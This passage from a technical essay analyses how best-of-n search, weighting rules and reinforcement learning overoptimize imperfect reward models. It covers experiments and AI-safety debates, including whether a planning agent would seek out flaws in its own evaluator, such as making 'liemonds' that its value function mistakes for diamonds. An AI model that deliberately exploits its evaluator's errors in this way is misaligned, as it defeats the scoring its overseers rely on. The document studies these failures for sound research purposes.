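leaving out constants and logarithms, where $R$ is the highest possible score. The first term shrinks as the sample becomes more likely to contain an answer as good as those of $\pi^\star$. The second grows because best-of-n can make the answers with the largest errors up to $n$ times as likely, which raises the mean squared error on its chosen answers by up to the same factor. The best $n$ gives a shortfall of about $(R\,C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $R = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.1, compared with 0.03 for $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. On some problems best-of-n does about this badly however well the developer chooses $n$.

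Best-of-n does come close to the optimum under a stricter coverage condition, which limits how many times more likely $\pi^\star$ makes *each* output than the base model does, not just the average over outputs. The best-tenth policy meets this condition, since it makes no output more than ten times as likely. A policy that strongly favours a few very rare outputs may have good average coverage but fail the stricter condition.

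The pessimistic algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose gives each output the weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $c$ is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1. The algorithm draws one batch of outputs to estimate $c$. It then draws more, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. These weights are optimal when the penalty for leaving the reference policy uses the *chi-squared divergence*,

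$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big],$$

instead of the KL divergence. They grow in proportion to the score, not exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no output becomes more than 11 times as likely, while exponential weights at the same setting can make an output up to 22,000 times as likely.

With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall is of the order of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and adding candidates doesn't weaken this guarantee. The true score can still fall as the number of candidates grows, but not below the guaranteed level. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic algorithm's accuracy hardly fell.

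The shape of the weights matters a great deal in the earlier example, where ordinary outputs have normally distributed values and errors and one output in a thousand is broken, scoring 10 but worth −5. With each rule at its best setting and no limit on candidates for the last three, the results are:

| Rule | Best setting | Chance of a broken output | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n = 43$ | 4% | 1.27 |
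| Quantilization | top 2.5% | 4% | 1.40 |
| Chi-squared weights | $c = 1.15$ | 5% | 0.94 |
| Exponential weights | $\lambda = 3.2$ | 2% | 0.20 |

Exponential weights do worst because the broken outputs score so high that only a very high temperature keeps them rare. At that temperature, the search barely favours good outputs over mediocre ones. Best-of-n and quantilization use only the order of the scores, so a score of 10 helps a broken output no more than a score of 6 would. Soft best-of-n can avoid the problem by limiting $n$ as well as raising the temperature.

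### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

None of these rules distinguishes between two candidates with the same score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual candidates by subtracting a penalty. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's predictions tend to be poor on unusual answers, so they use its prediction error as the penalty and return the answer with the highest score after the subtraction.

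They tested this method, which they call caution, with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the penalty network only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested the method on MATH-500, which contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at 512 candidates.

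| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty raised peak accuracy and prevented most of the later decline. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak, though the paper describes it as improving steadily with more candidates. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty can't make a reward model useful on problems where the model's scores are misleading.

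On one GSM8K problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it didn't give the final number in the required format. The network had to be fairly weak. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately but led to fewer correct answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

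Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative, because it penalizes every departure from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. They report difficulty getting it to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. Their own method assumes that the reward model's worst errors occur on answers that look unusual, so it misses errors on familiar-looking answers and can reject an excellent answer for being original.

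Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, measure familiarity without training a network, by adding a bonus for an answer's average similarity in meaning to the other candidates. This bonus beat ordinary best-of-n in a wide range of settings, while adding a KL penalty instead brought no improvement in most cases. One reason is that a KL penalty treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different outputs. The similarity bonus requires comparing every pair of candidates, so its computation grows with the square of $n$.

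### A temperature rule for planners

Bakshi and Bose derive a bound that a robot planner can apply to its own candidate plans. Let the planner have $N$ plans with true returns $J_i$, learned returns $\hat J_i$ and errors $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. It multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by $w_i$, and these factors average 1. The believed gain over equal weights is the average of $(w_i - 1)\hat J_i$, and the true gain is the average of $(w_i - 1)J_i$. Their difference is

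$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,e_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e).$$

Subtracting the mean error $\bar e$ changes nothing because the $w_i - 1$ sum to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, so

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \;\le\; \sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans. As in best-of-n, an error shared by every plan does no harm. The bound is exact for errors that overrate each plan in proportion to its extra weight.

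If we know only that the errors have a spread of at most $\sigma$, we can guarantee a true gain of at least $\hat\Delta - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The same inequality limits the believed gain $\hat\Delta$ to $\mathrm{sd}(\hat J)\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So when $\sigma$ is at least $\mathrm{sd}(\hat J)$, the spread of the learned returns, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and equal weights are the safest choice.

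When $\sigma$ is smaller, the best weights have the same form as in the algorithm by Huang and colleagues, with a temperature $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Lowering the temperature increases both the believed gain and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Each further unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ adds $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to the believed gain and $\sigma$ to the possible error, so the planner should stop where

$$\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sigma.$$

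Picking the single best of 256 plans is far beyond this point unless the evaluator is excellent. Its $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is $\sqrt{255}$, or about 16, while the highest of 256 normally distributed returns is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. So the guarantee is positive only if the errors' spread is below about 18% of the learned returns' spread, which requires a correlation of about 0.98 between true and learned returns.

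The planner still needs a value for $\sigma$. Disagreement among five reward models underestimated the errors' spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by true return, or ask a person to rank them, and count the share $a$ that the reward model orders the same way. Assuming normal distributions, they set

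$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{sd}(\hat J)\sqrt{1 - \hat\rho^2}.$$

If the reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly, $\hat\rho$ is 0.71 and $\sigma$ is 0.71 times the spread of the learned returns. If the model orders 50% or fewer correctly, the planner doesn't search.

### How the fixes performed on robots

Bakshi and Bose compared these fixes on the tasks where hard search had done damage. The table gives the average true return.

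| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, ensemble mean minus one standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
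| Chi-squared weights, temperature from 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The rule calibrated on 100 pairs was the safest. With synthetic labels it kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task and 86% on the plate task, and it succeeded in every run. With human labels it did not search. But it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper, and on the two arm tasks it did no better than equal weights. Its main benefit was avoiding the damage from search. On the window task, where search helps, it lost some of the gain.

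The bound covers one decision at a time. When given the true spread of the errors, the rule didn't lose in any of 2,042 recorded states, but it can't prevent losses from consequences beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates on their vision-language-action model. Soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm in the verifier responded too weakly to commands, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With random errors in object positions, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Each gain comes from the best of four temperatures for that type of error. With 600 episodes per setting, a gain of 4 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent, so the evidence for it is modest.

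They also refitted the relative weights of safety and progress, using accurate scores for some of the candidates. On the hardest human-interaction tasks with an arm that responded too strongly, results then rose from 80% to 86% between 30 and 75 candidates instead of declining. But across all the tasks held out from fitting, refitting barely helped when the arm responded too strongly, and it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm responded too weakly.

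### Errors that the evaluator is confident about

A selection rule that uses only the evaluator's output can't separate deserved high scores from confident mistakes. The missed unsafe choices that Khattar and colleagues counted are such mistakes, and soft selection only makes them less likely. Ensembles and unfamiliarity penalties add information, but an ensemble fails if its members share the mistake, and an unfamiliarity penalty fails if the bad output looks ordinary.

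Even information from outside the evaluator helps only if its source doesn't share the evaluator's error. Bakshi and Bose tested this by having two researchers rank the 100 calibration pairs for the drawer task. With rankings from the researcher who had also labelled the reward model's training data, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded every time. Both researchers had called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made the reward model look more accurate on the rest. After a correction for the ties, the robot succeeded in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings.

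New labels for the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on pairs from episodes in which the planner searched against an earlier reward model. This raised the return from hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 834. Adding the ensemble penalty raised it to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

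## The claim that amortized policies are less prone to Goodhart's law

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge called amortized agents "likely much safer overall", but he didn't mention Goodhart's law. He argued that in new situations, a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave in ways that differ arbitrarily from anything it did before. An amortized agent can only generalize from its training data, so Millidge expected it to stay close to its past behaviour. The main risk he saw was that the network would generalize wrongly.

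The commenter who had suggested comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same reward model also made the link to Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted different formulas to the two methods. The commenter took this as evidence of a real difference but didn't say which method was better.

Neither of them argued that amortized policies are less prone to Goodhart's law, but Millidge's reasons suggest an argument for it:

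1. Runtime search selects for high proxy scores on every input, and selects harder as it gets more computation.
2. Harder selection leads to the candidates on which the evaluator errs most.
3. An amortized policy doesn't consult the evaluator when it runs. It repeats what worked in training.
4. A one-off error is hard to learn, so only errors that recur across many inputs can enter the policy.

The argument works fairly well for a policy trained to imitate good examples, but much less well for one trained by reinforcement learning on the evaluator's scores, which is the fairer comparison with search.

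### Selection at runtime and in training

Best-of-n selects more aggressively as $n$ grows, which can increase the harm. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts the win rate as judged by the reward model with the shortfall in true score, which can grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the apparent win rate from 91% to 99.9% and can make the shortfall ten times as large. This is a worst case. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the true score keeps rising as $n$ grows.

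Runtime search doesn't have to apply more selection pressure as computation increases, though. The same paper proposes a randomized version of best-of-n that protects the privacy of the preference data. If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the average error in the chosen answer's score levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ as $n$ grows, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of randomness. Soft best-of-n at temperature $\sigma$ has the same limit.

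Reinforcement learning also selects more strongly for high scores with more computation, but it does so before deployment. Without a KL penalty, a flexible enough policy trained for long enough would give the highest-scoring answer to every training prompt, just as an unlimited search would. Millidge wrote that with infinite computation a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one only becomes a perfect model of its dataset. That holds if the dataset is fixed, but another commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, developers would spend extra computation on gathering more experience. When they train against a reward model, that experience comes from a policy that already favours high scores.

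### Reaching the evaluator's errors

How much selection can exploit the evaluator's errors depends on where the candidates come from. Best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limit doesn't apply to a robot planner that refines its actions over many rounds, or to reinforcement learning without a penalty.

An amortized policy can reach some evaluator errors that runtime sampling can't, because reinforcement learning can shift the policy in stages. Suppose a reward model overrates superlatives, and the number of superlatives in the reference policy's answers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. An answer with 20 superlatives then has a probability of about $10^{-19}$, so best-of-n will never find one in practice. But once reinforcement learning has raised the mean to three, the share of answers with six or more superlatives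 rises from 0.06% to 8%, and further training can reinforce those answers.

### Acting without the evaluator

A policy that only imitates human demonstrations avoids the evaluator's errors, as the cloned policy did in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments. But a developer can also avoid those errors by turning off the search.

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, "what worked in training" means whatever scored highly. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write them and will do so for new users even with no evaluator present. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimization against an imperfect proxy "inevitably" harms true quality at high KL divergence, both in PPO and in methods that learn from preferences directly. "Inevitably" is too strong, because some kinds of error never lower the true score, but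 the experiments mostly support the conclusion.

### One-off errors and recurring ones

The argument's best point is that a policy can't easily learn to produce high-scoring answers that it rarely samples. Suppose that for one particular prompt, one answer in 10,000 is garbled text to which the reward model gives its highest score. Best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time. A training run that draws 100 answers to that prompt has about a 1% chance of including it, and one sample may not change the policy much. After training, the policy will probably still write it about once in 10,000 attempts.

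When a trick fools the evaluator on every prompt, an amortized policy is more prone to exploit it than runtime search is. If one answer in 100,000 uses the trick, best-of-100 returns such an answer for about 0.1% of prompts. A training run that samples a million answers will include about ten that use it. Because all prompts share the same parameters, reinforcing the trick on one prompt can make it more common on others. Later batches then contain more examples to reinforce, and the policy may end up using the trick in nearly every answer.

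Sharing parameters thus protects a policy against one-off evaluator errors but spreads the effects of recurring ones. The documented failures of trained policies, such as longer answers, more lists, and a robot that opens the wrong drawer, fit this pattern. But researchers would also notice a repeated failure more easily than unrelated mistakes, so the record may exaggerate how cleanly training separates one-off errors from recurring ones.

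### The case for filtering

Some researchers have argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning is more prone to Goodhart's law than selecting among finished answers. They debated this in December 2022 in the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris (2022) had written that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) didn't seem worse to him than prompting or filtering as a way to make a model helpful.

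David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, disagreed. He argued that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". A model trained to predict internet text has learned some of the correlations between what impresses raters and what they actually want. For example, an answer that looks well reasoned is more likely to be coherent. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to break these correlations and produce only the impressive features. Filtering doesn't change the model, so the answers that pass are more likely to also have the qualities raters want.

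Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should end up at the reference policy multiplied by an exponential factor in the reward. He saw no general reason why this would break more correlations than best-of-n. He said that which method does worse at a given reward depends on the joint distribution of the overseer's scores and true value. He wasn't fully satisfied with an argument that relied on the penalty. He also cited Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that the relationship between gold and proxy scores was similar under both methods. Dalrymple answered that their gold score corresponds to a person clicking thumbs up or down. He was worried about a gap their experiment didn't measure, between that click and the judgement of a whole research group with unlimited time.

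### The truth-and-persuasion example

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, gave Dalrymple's argument a mathematical form. Their model has three parts. Part A tries to be both true and persuasive, part B only true, and part C only persuasive. They produce independent, normally distributed amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$, with means $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$, $\mu_C$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A$, $\sigma_B$, $\sigma_C$. The model mixes them with weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that sum to 1, which gives an answer with

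$$\text{truth } T = \alpha a + \beta b, \qquad \text{persuasiveness } P = \alpha a + \gamma c.$$

The evaluator measures only persuasiveness. Filtering keeps the weights as they are, and the expected truth of an answer with persuasiveness $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = \alpha\mu_A + \beta\mu_B + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma_A^2}{\alpha^2\sigma_A^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_C^2}\,(p - \alpha\mu_A - \gamma\mu_C).$$

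Truth rises with persuasiveness as long as part A has some weight. Marks and his co-workers assumed that reinforcement learning changes the weights but not the parts. Under that assumption, it puts all the weight on whichever of A and C is more persuasive on average.

For example, suppose the three weights start equal, and $\mu_B$ and all standard deviations are 1. Both methods then raise average persuasiveness from 1 to 2, and best-of-n needs about 36 samples to do so.

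| Average output of A and C | Truth at the start | After filtering | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, C = 2 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| A = 2, C = 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Marks's group gave two cases, and only the first supports Dalrymple. If purely persuasive answers get the highest reward, filtering nearly doubles the share of truthful answers, while reinforcement learning eliminates them. If answers that are both truthful and persuasive get the highest reward, reinforcement learning does better than filtering.

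Filtering is also weak when C is very persuasive. If C averages 6 and A averages 1, reinforcement learning reaches a persuasiveness of 6, while best-of-n would need more than 100 trillion samples to match it. Part of filtering's safety in this example comes from being unable to reach that level.

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, objected that the result comes from the restriction on the model. Its weights must sum to 1, so it can't raise truth and persuasiveness together, whereas filtering can because it draws many samples and picks the best. He said that with a KL penalty, the mismatch can arise only from such a limit on what the model can represent. Without a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the details of training, and he wasn't sure which method would do better.

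Marks partly agreed. He thought it mattered more that the model can only produce mixtures of three fixed distributions, and he doubted that real networks could match the ideal penalized policy very closely either. He also doubted that his example explained the overoptimization seen in experiments, because that also occurs with best-of-n, which never fails in his example.

### Shifted distributions and 30 nats

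Erik Jenner offered a simpler case. Let the proxy score $X$ and the true value $Y$ be jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sample with the highest $X$ out of 1,000 has an average $X$ of 3.24 and an average $Y$ of $3.24\rho$. Training could instead shift the distribution so that a single sample has an average $X$ of 3.24. If it shifts only $X$, the average $Y$ stays at zero.

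A KL penalty discourages this. Moving the averages of $X$ and $Y$ to $s$ and $t$, without changing their spread or correlation, has a divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2 - 2\rho s t + t^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

For a given $s$, the divergence is smallest at $t = \rho s$, the same gain in true value that filtering would bring. With $\rho = 0.7$ and $s = 3.24$, that shift produces a divergence of 5.2 nats, while shifting $X$ alone produces 10.3. With $\rho = 0.3$, the divergences are 5.2 and 5.8, so the penalty does little to preserve a weak correlation during training. This supports Shlegeris's view for a policy that reaches the optimum. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, however, the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

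Lawrence Chan pointed out in the same debate that reinforcement learning often moves a model 30 nats or more from the base model, while nobody will ever sample $e^{30}$ (about $10^{13}$) answers. The comparison makes sense if the 30 nats measure KL divergence, for which the best-of-n formula gives about $3 \times 10^{13}$ samples. Chan wrote of sentences with a cross-entropy of 30 nats, but even an ordinary paragraph is that improbable under the model that wrote it. He added that best-of-$10^{13}$ wouldn't clearly be safe either. Jenner similarly suspected that filtering seems safer because people never filter hard enough to satisfy raters as well as a fine-tuned model does.

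Dalrymple and Jenner disagreed about what extreme filtering would find. Dalrymple expected that some of the answers people approve of most are also among the most useful, so approval and usefulness needn't conflict at the extreme. Jenner thought the answers people find most convincing might be simple and false, in which case both filtering and reinforcement learning would fail. Rohin Shah suggested that filtering might have a worse problem with extremes than reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can change how the model produces its answers, while filtering can raise the score only by sampling more and more unusual ones.

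### One sentence with an enormous score

Chan also constructed an example in which the KL penalty fails and filtering works. A model can write a million normal sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. All of the sentences are equally likely. Filtering for scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal sentences and the adversarial one, so the adversarial sentence comes up about once in 10,000 samples. Best-of-1,000 returns it 0.1% of the time.

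The ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ gives each sentence a weight of $e^{r/\lambda}$. The outlier outweighs all the other sentences combined when $e^{100{,}000/\lambda}$ exceeds about a million, which happens when $\lambda$ is below about 7,200.

| Method | Chance of the outlier | Average score otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 5{,}000$ | 99.8% | 50.2 |
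| KL penalty, $\lambda = 7{,}200$ | about 50% | 50.1 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 2% | 50.1 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 14{,}500$ | 0.1% | 50.1 |

A coefficient large enough to control the outlier leaves the ordinary scores with almost no effect. At $\lambda = 7{,}200$, a sentence that scores 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one that scores 0.

The example also clears up a disagreement between Dalrymple and Shlegeris about whether penalized reinforcement learning is equivalent to filtering. The filtered policy is the closest to the reference if every output has to score above a threshold. If only the average has to reach a target, the closest is the exponentially weighted policy, which can meet the target with a few enormous scores. Filtering for scores above 99 raises the average normal score from 50 to 99.5, with a divergence of 4.6 nats. Giving the outlier a probability of 0.05%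 raises the overall average by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.003 nats, but doesn't improve the other answers.

The theorem by Kwa and colleagues is a general form of this result for heavy-tailed errors. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

Chan himself mentioned one remedy, clipping the scores. If nothing can score above 100, the penalized policy at $\lambda = 0.1$ returns the outlier 0.1% of the time and otherwise averages 99.9, exactly like best-of-1,000. So the difference between the two methods comes from using the size of the scores rather than their order, not from whether the optimization happens at runtime.

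Real training may also never sample the outlier. If a run samples 1,000 answers to the prompt, the chance that the outlier is among them is 0.1%. If it is, an update proportional to the score would push about 2,000 times as hard towards the outlier as towards the best normal sentence. The trained policy would therefore most likely write the outlier as rarely as before, with a small chance of writing it almost every time. Best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% risk of returning the outlier each time it is used, which a short test could easily miss.

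### What each method needs from its reward model

Whether a method uses the order of rewards or their size also matters when the reward model is good. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the best answer in the sample. The same reward model can be very poor for reinforcement learning.

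A policy learns from differences in reward between the answers it is likely to write. A reward model can rank these answers perfectly while giving them almost identical scores. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is then at least of the order of

$$\left(\text{average variance of the reward under the starting policy}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Training with a reward model that ranks answers perfectly takes arbitrarily long as the variance of its rewards approaches zero. Training can be fast with a reward model that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly, provided it scores one good answer far above the rest.

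The team tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different amounts of data from the language model's own answers, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Pairs of the policy's own answers ranked correctly |
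|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Proxy trained only on other answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the team built to be accurate but slow to raise the true score.

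These results show slow learning, not overoptimization, so they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning exploits errors more than search does. When the team trained policies for longer on a proxy, the true reward sometimes fell, and it levelled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward itself. Inaccurate proxies were more prone to this. The results still complicate the comparison, because a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly has no errors for best-of-n to exploit but may barely train a policy. One reward model can favour search and another reinforcement learning, so an experiment with a single reward model can't settle which method is better in general.

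The same theory supports the point about flukes. If all answers get the same low reward except one, which the starting policy writes with probability at most $1/T^2$, the time needed to learn that answer grows at least in proportion to $T$. The proof assumes that training uses exact averages over all possible answers, whereas a real run also has to sample the rare answer first. It also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover a score as extreme as Chan's outlier.

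### Distilling best-of-n into a policy

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of amortization is to train a policy to copy what best-of-n would return. *BOND* (2024) does this to get the benefits of best-of-n from a single sample, and describes several earlier variants. The simplest fine-tunes the language model on the answers best-of-n selects, as the commenter on Millidge's post had proposed. Another also trains the model to prefer the best answer in each set of n to the worst.

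Acting without the evaluator does not by itself protect a policy from the evaluator's errors. A policy that perfectly copied best-of-n would return each answer exactly as often as best-of-n does, so it would have the same true score and the same share of overrated answers. In the earlier example with one broken output in a thousand, the best of 1,000 candidates was broken 63% of the time, and the copy's single answer would be broken just as often.

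Repeated distillation can apply much more selection than any feasible search. *Faster WIND* (2024) studies an iterative form, in which the distilled policy supplies the candidates for the next round. Picking the best of 8 answers, each already the best of 8, amounts to picking the best of 64, so after $k$ perfect rounds with the same reward model, the policy matches best-of-$8^k$. Fifteen rounds correspond to about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ candidates and a divergence of 30 nats from the reference policy, although each round needs only 8 samples per prompt. Amortization makes this possible because each round keeps the selection done in earlier ones, whereas a runtime search that always starts from the same reference policy has to begin again for every answer.

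In practice, a distilled policy copies best-of-$n$ imperfectly, and the imperfections could reduce overoptimization. A network trained on winning answers will learn the features they share more easily than the flukes that made individual answers win. Comparing overoptimization in best-of-$n$ and in a policy distilled from it, on new prompts and with the same $n$, would show how much this helps, but no published study seems to have done so.

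### The version of the claim that survives

For policies trained purely by imitation, the claim is true but not very informative. They can't learn the errors of an evaluator that had no part in their training, or benefit from its knowledge. If an evaluator chose the training examples, they reflect its errors. In a later comment on Shlegeris's post, Roger Dearnaley suggested a compromise in which the reward signal is applied to existing text or to samples from people or a weaker model, but never to the policy's own outputs. A very capable model then can't game the evaluator during training. Selection is also limited by what the dataset contains. Keeping the top 1% of a fixed dataset amounts to 4.6 nats of selection, however long training lasts. Dearnaley noted that this approach would probably need more feedback, because much of it would concern answers the policy would never write.

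The general claim fails for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same evaluator. Such a policy learns the evaluator's recurring errors, and training can move it much further from the reference policy than best-of-n can. The policy is still less exposed to errors specific to a single input, because it can't search for them at runtime. The size of this advantage depends on what share of an evaluator's harmful errors are specific to one input, which nobody seems to have measured.

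A trained policy is also easier to test, because its training against the evaluator ends before deployment and developers can examine the same policy that users will get. With runtime search, a test at a small $n$ can miss failures that appear at a larger $n$. Millidge also expected that developers could predict, before deployment, how amortized agents would behave outside their training data. A commenter doubted this, because nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations to test.

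## Whether a planning agent would search for flaws in its own evaluator

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a very capable agent that combines a trained policy with runtime search would look for flaws in its own value function. Some expect its planner to do so, which means the value function would have to be robust to adversarial search by the agent itself. Others think an agent that can choose how it plans would have no reason to look for these flaws and good reason not to.

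### The planner as an adversary

In early 2023, a participant in an online discussion asked why an AI's safety properties should have to withstand an adversary if nobody is attacking it. One commenter, here called the proponent, replied that the agent's own planner is the adversary, and described an agent with four parts:

- a value network, which predicts how good a state of the world is
- an action network, which suggests promising actions
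- a world model, which predicts what those actions would lead to
- a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the other three to explore possible futures and picks the action with the highest-valued outcomes.

Suppose the value network gives a very high value to some strange states that people would consider bad. The search favours high values and has no information about what people would think, so it will choose those states if the action network and world model lead it to them. The proponent couldn't think of a design for a reinforcement learning agent that could exceed human performance without searching for such states.

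Agents like this exist. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studies MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has all four parts and learns its world model instead of being given the rules. Simple robot planners have also exploited learned rewards in experiments. The disagreement is about agents that can reason about their own planning.

### An agent that chooses how to plan

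A second commenter objected that the planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses. People don't consider every possible plan and take the one that feels best. They build on strategies that have worked, and they avoid methods likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing plan possible. An agent could use its planner to find a route to a bar or a way to get promoted without having it search for whatever would maximize its value function's output.

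Alex Turner (2022) develops this view in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, where he defines a value as anything that influences decisions in certain situations. Valuing candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as one that makes a person more likely to reach for candy when it is in view. Someone who lost one of these rules would still value candy. In Turner's account, such values direct planning, and the planner does not search for whatever activates them most strongly.

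He contrasts two imaginary children. The first cares about doing what his mother would *evaluate* as working hard, while the second cares about working hard. If the mother overrates plans that involve an attractive gym teacher, only the first child benefits from making such plans. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the system's training signal comes from that helper, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output.

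Turner accepts that the second child still has to judge which plans involve hard work and can be wrong, but he distinguishes small errors from maximal ones. Someone choosing among three research projects may misjudge one, but probably not disastrously. A search through every possible plan would also consider plans to build a superintelligence that persuades the planner to approve of it.

### Diamonds and liemonds

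The two commenters tested their positions on an agent trained to make diamonds. "Liemonds" are imitations that its value function counts as diamonds, and they are much easier to produce. The proponent imagined the agent choosing what to think about from three options: simulating other, possibly hostile superintelligences, finding better ways to make diamonds, or finding ways to make liemonds. In this scenario, a reflective agent rejects the first option because it expects to be manipulated. It then chooses to look for ways to make liemonds because it expects them to score highest.

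The objector asked why the agent would think of liemonds at all. Making them takes different steps from making diamonds, and training has rewarded only the steps that lead to diamonds. If the agent wants to know more, it might study geology or visit jewellers, and it will mostly learn about real diamonds. Its successes then reinforce the habits that produced them.

The proponent answered that intelligent agents think of things they have never encountered, as Nikola Tesla did with the three-phase motor. Someone who values saving lives might think of freezing people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, even though that value developed around living bodies. An agent that can think of opening a print shop to earn money can also think of printing counterfeit notes.

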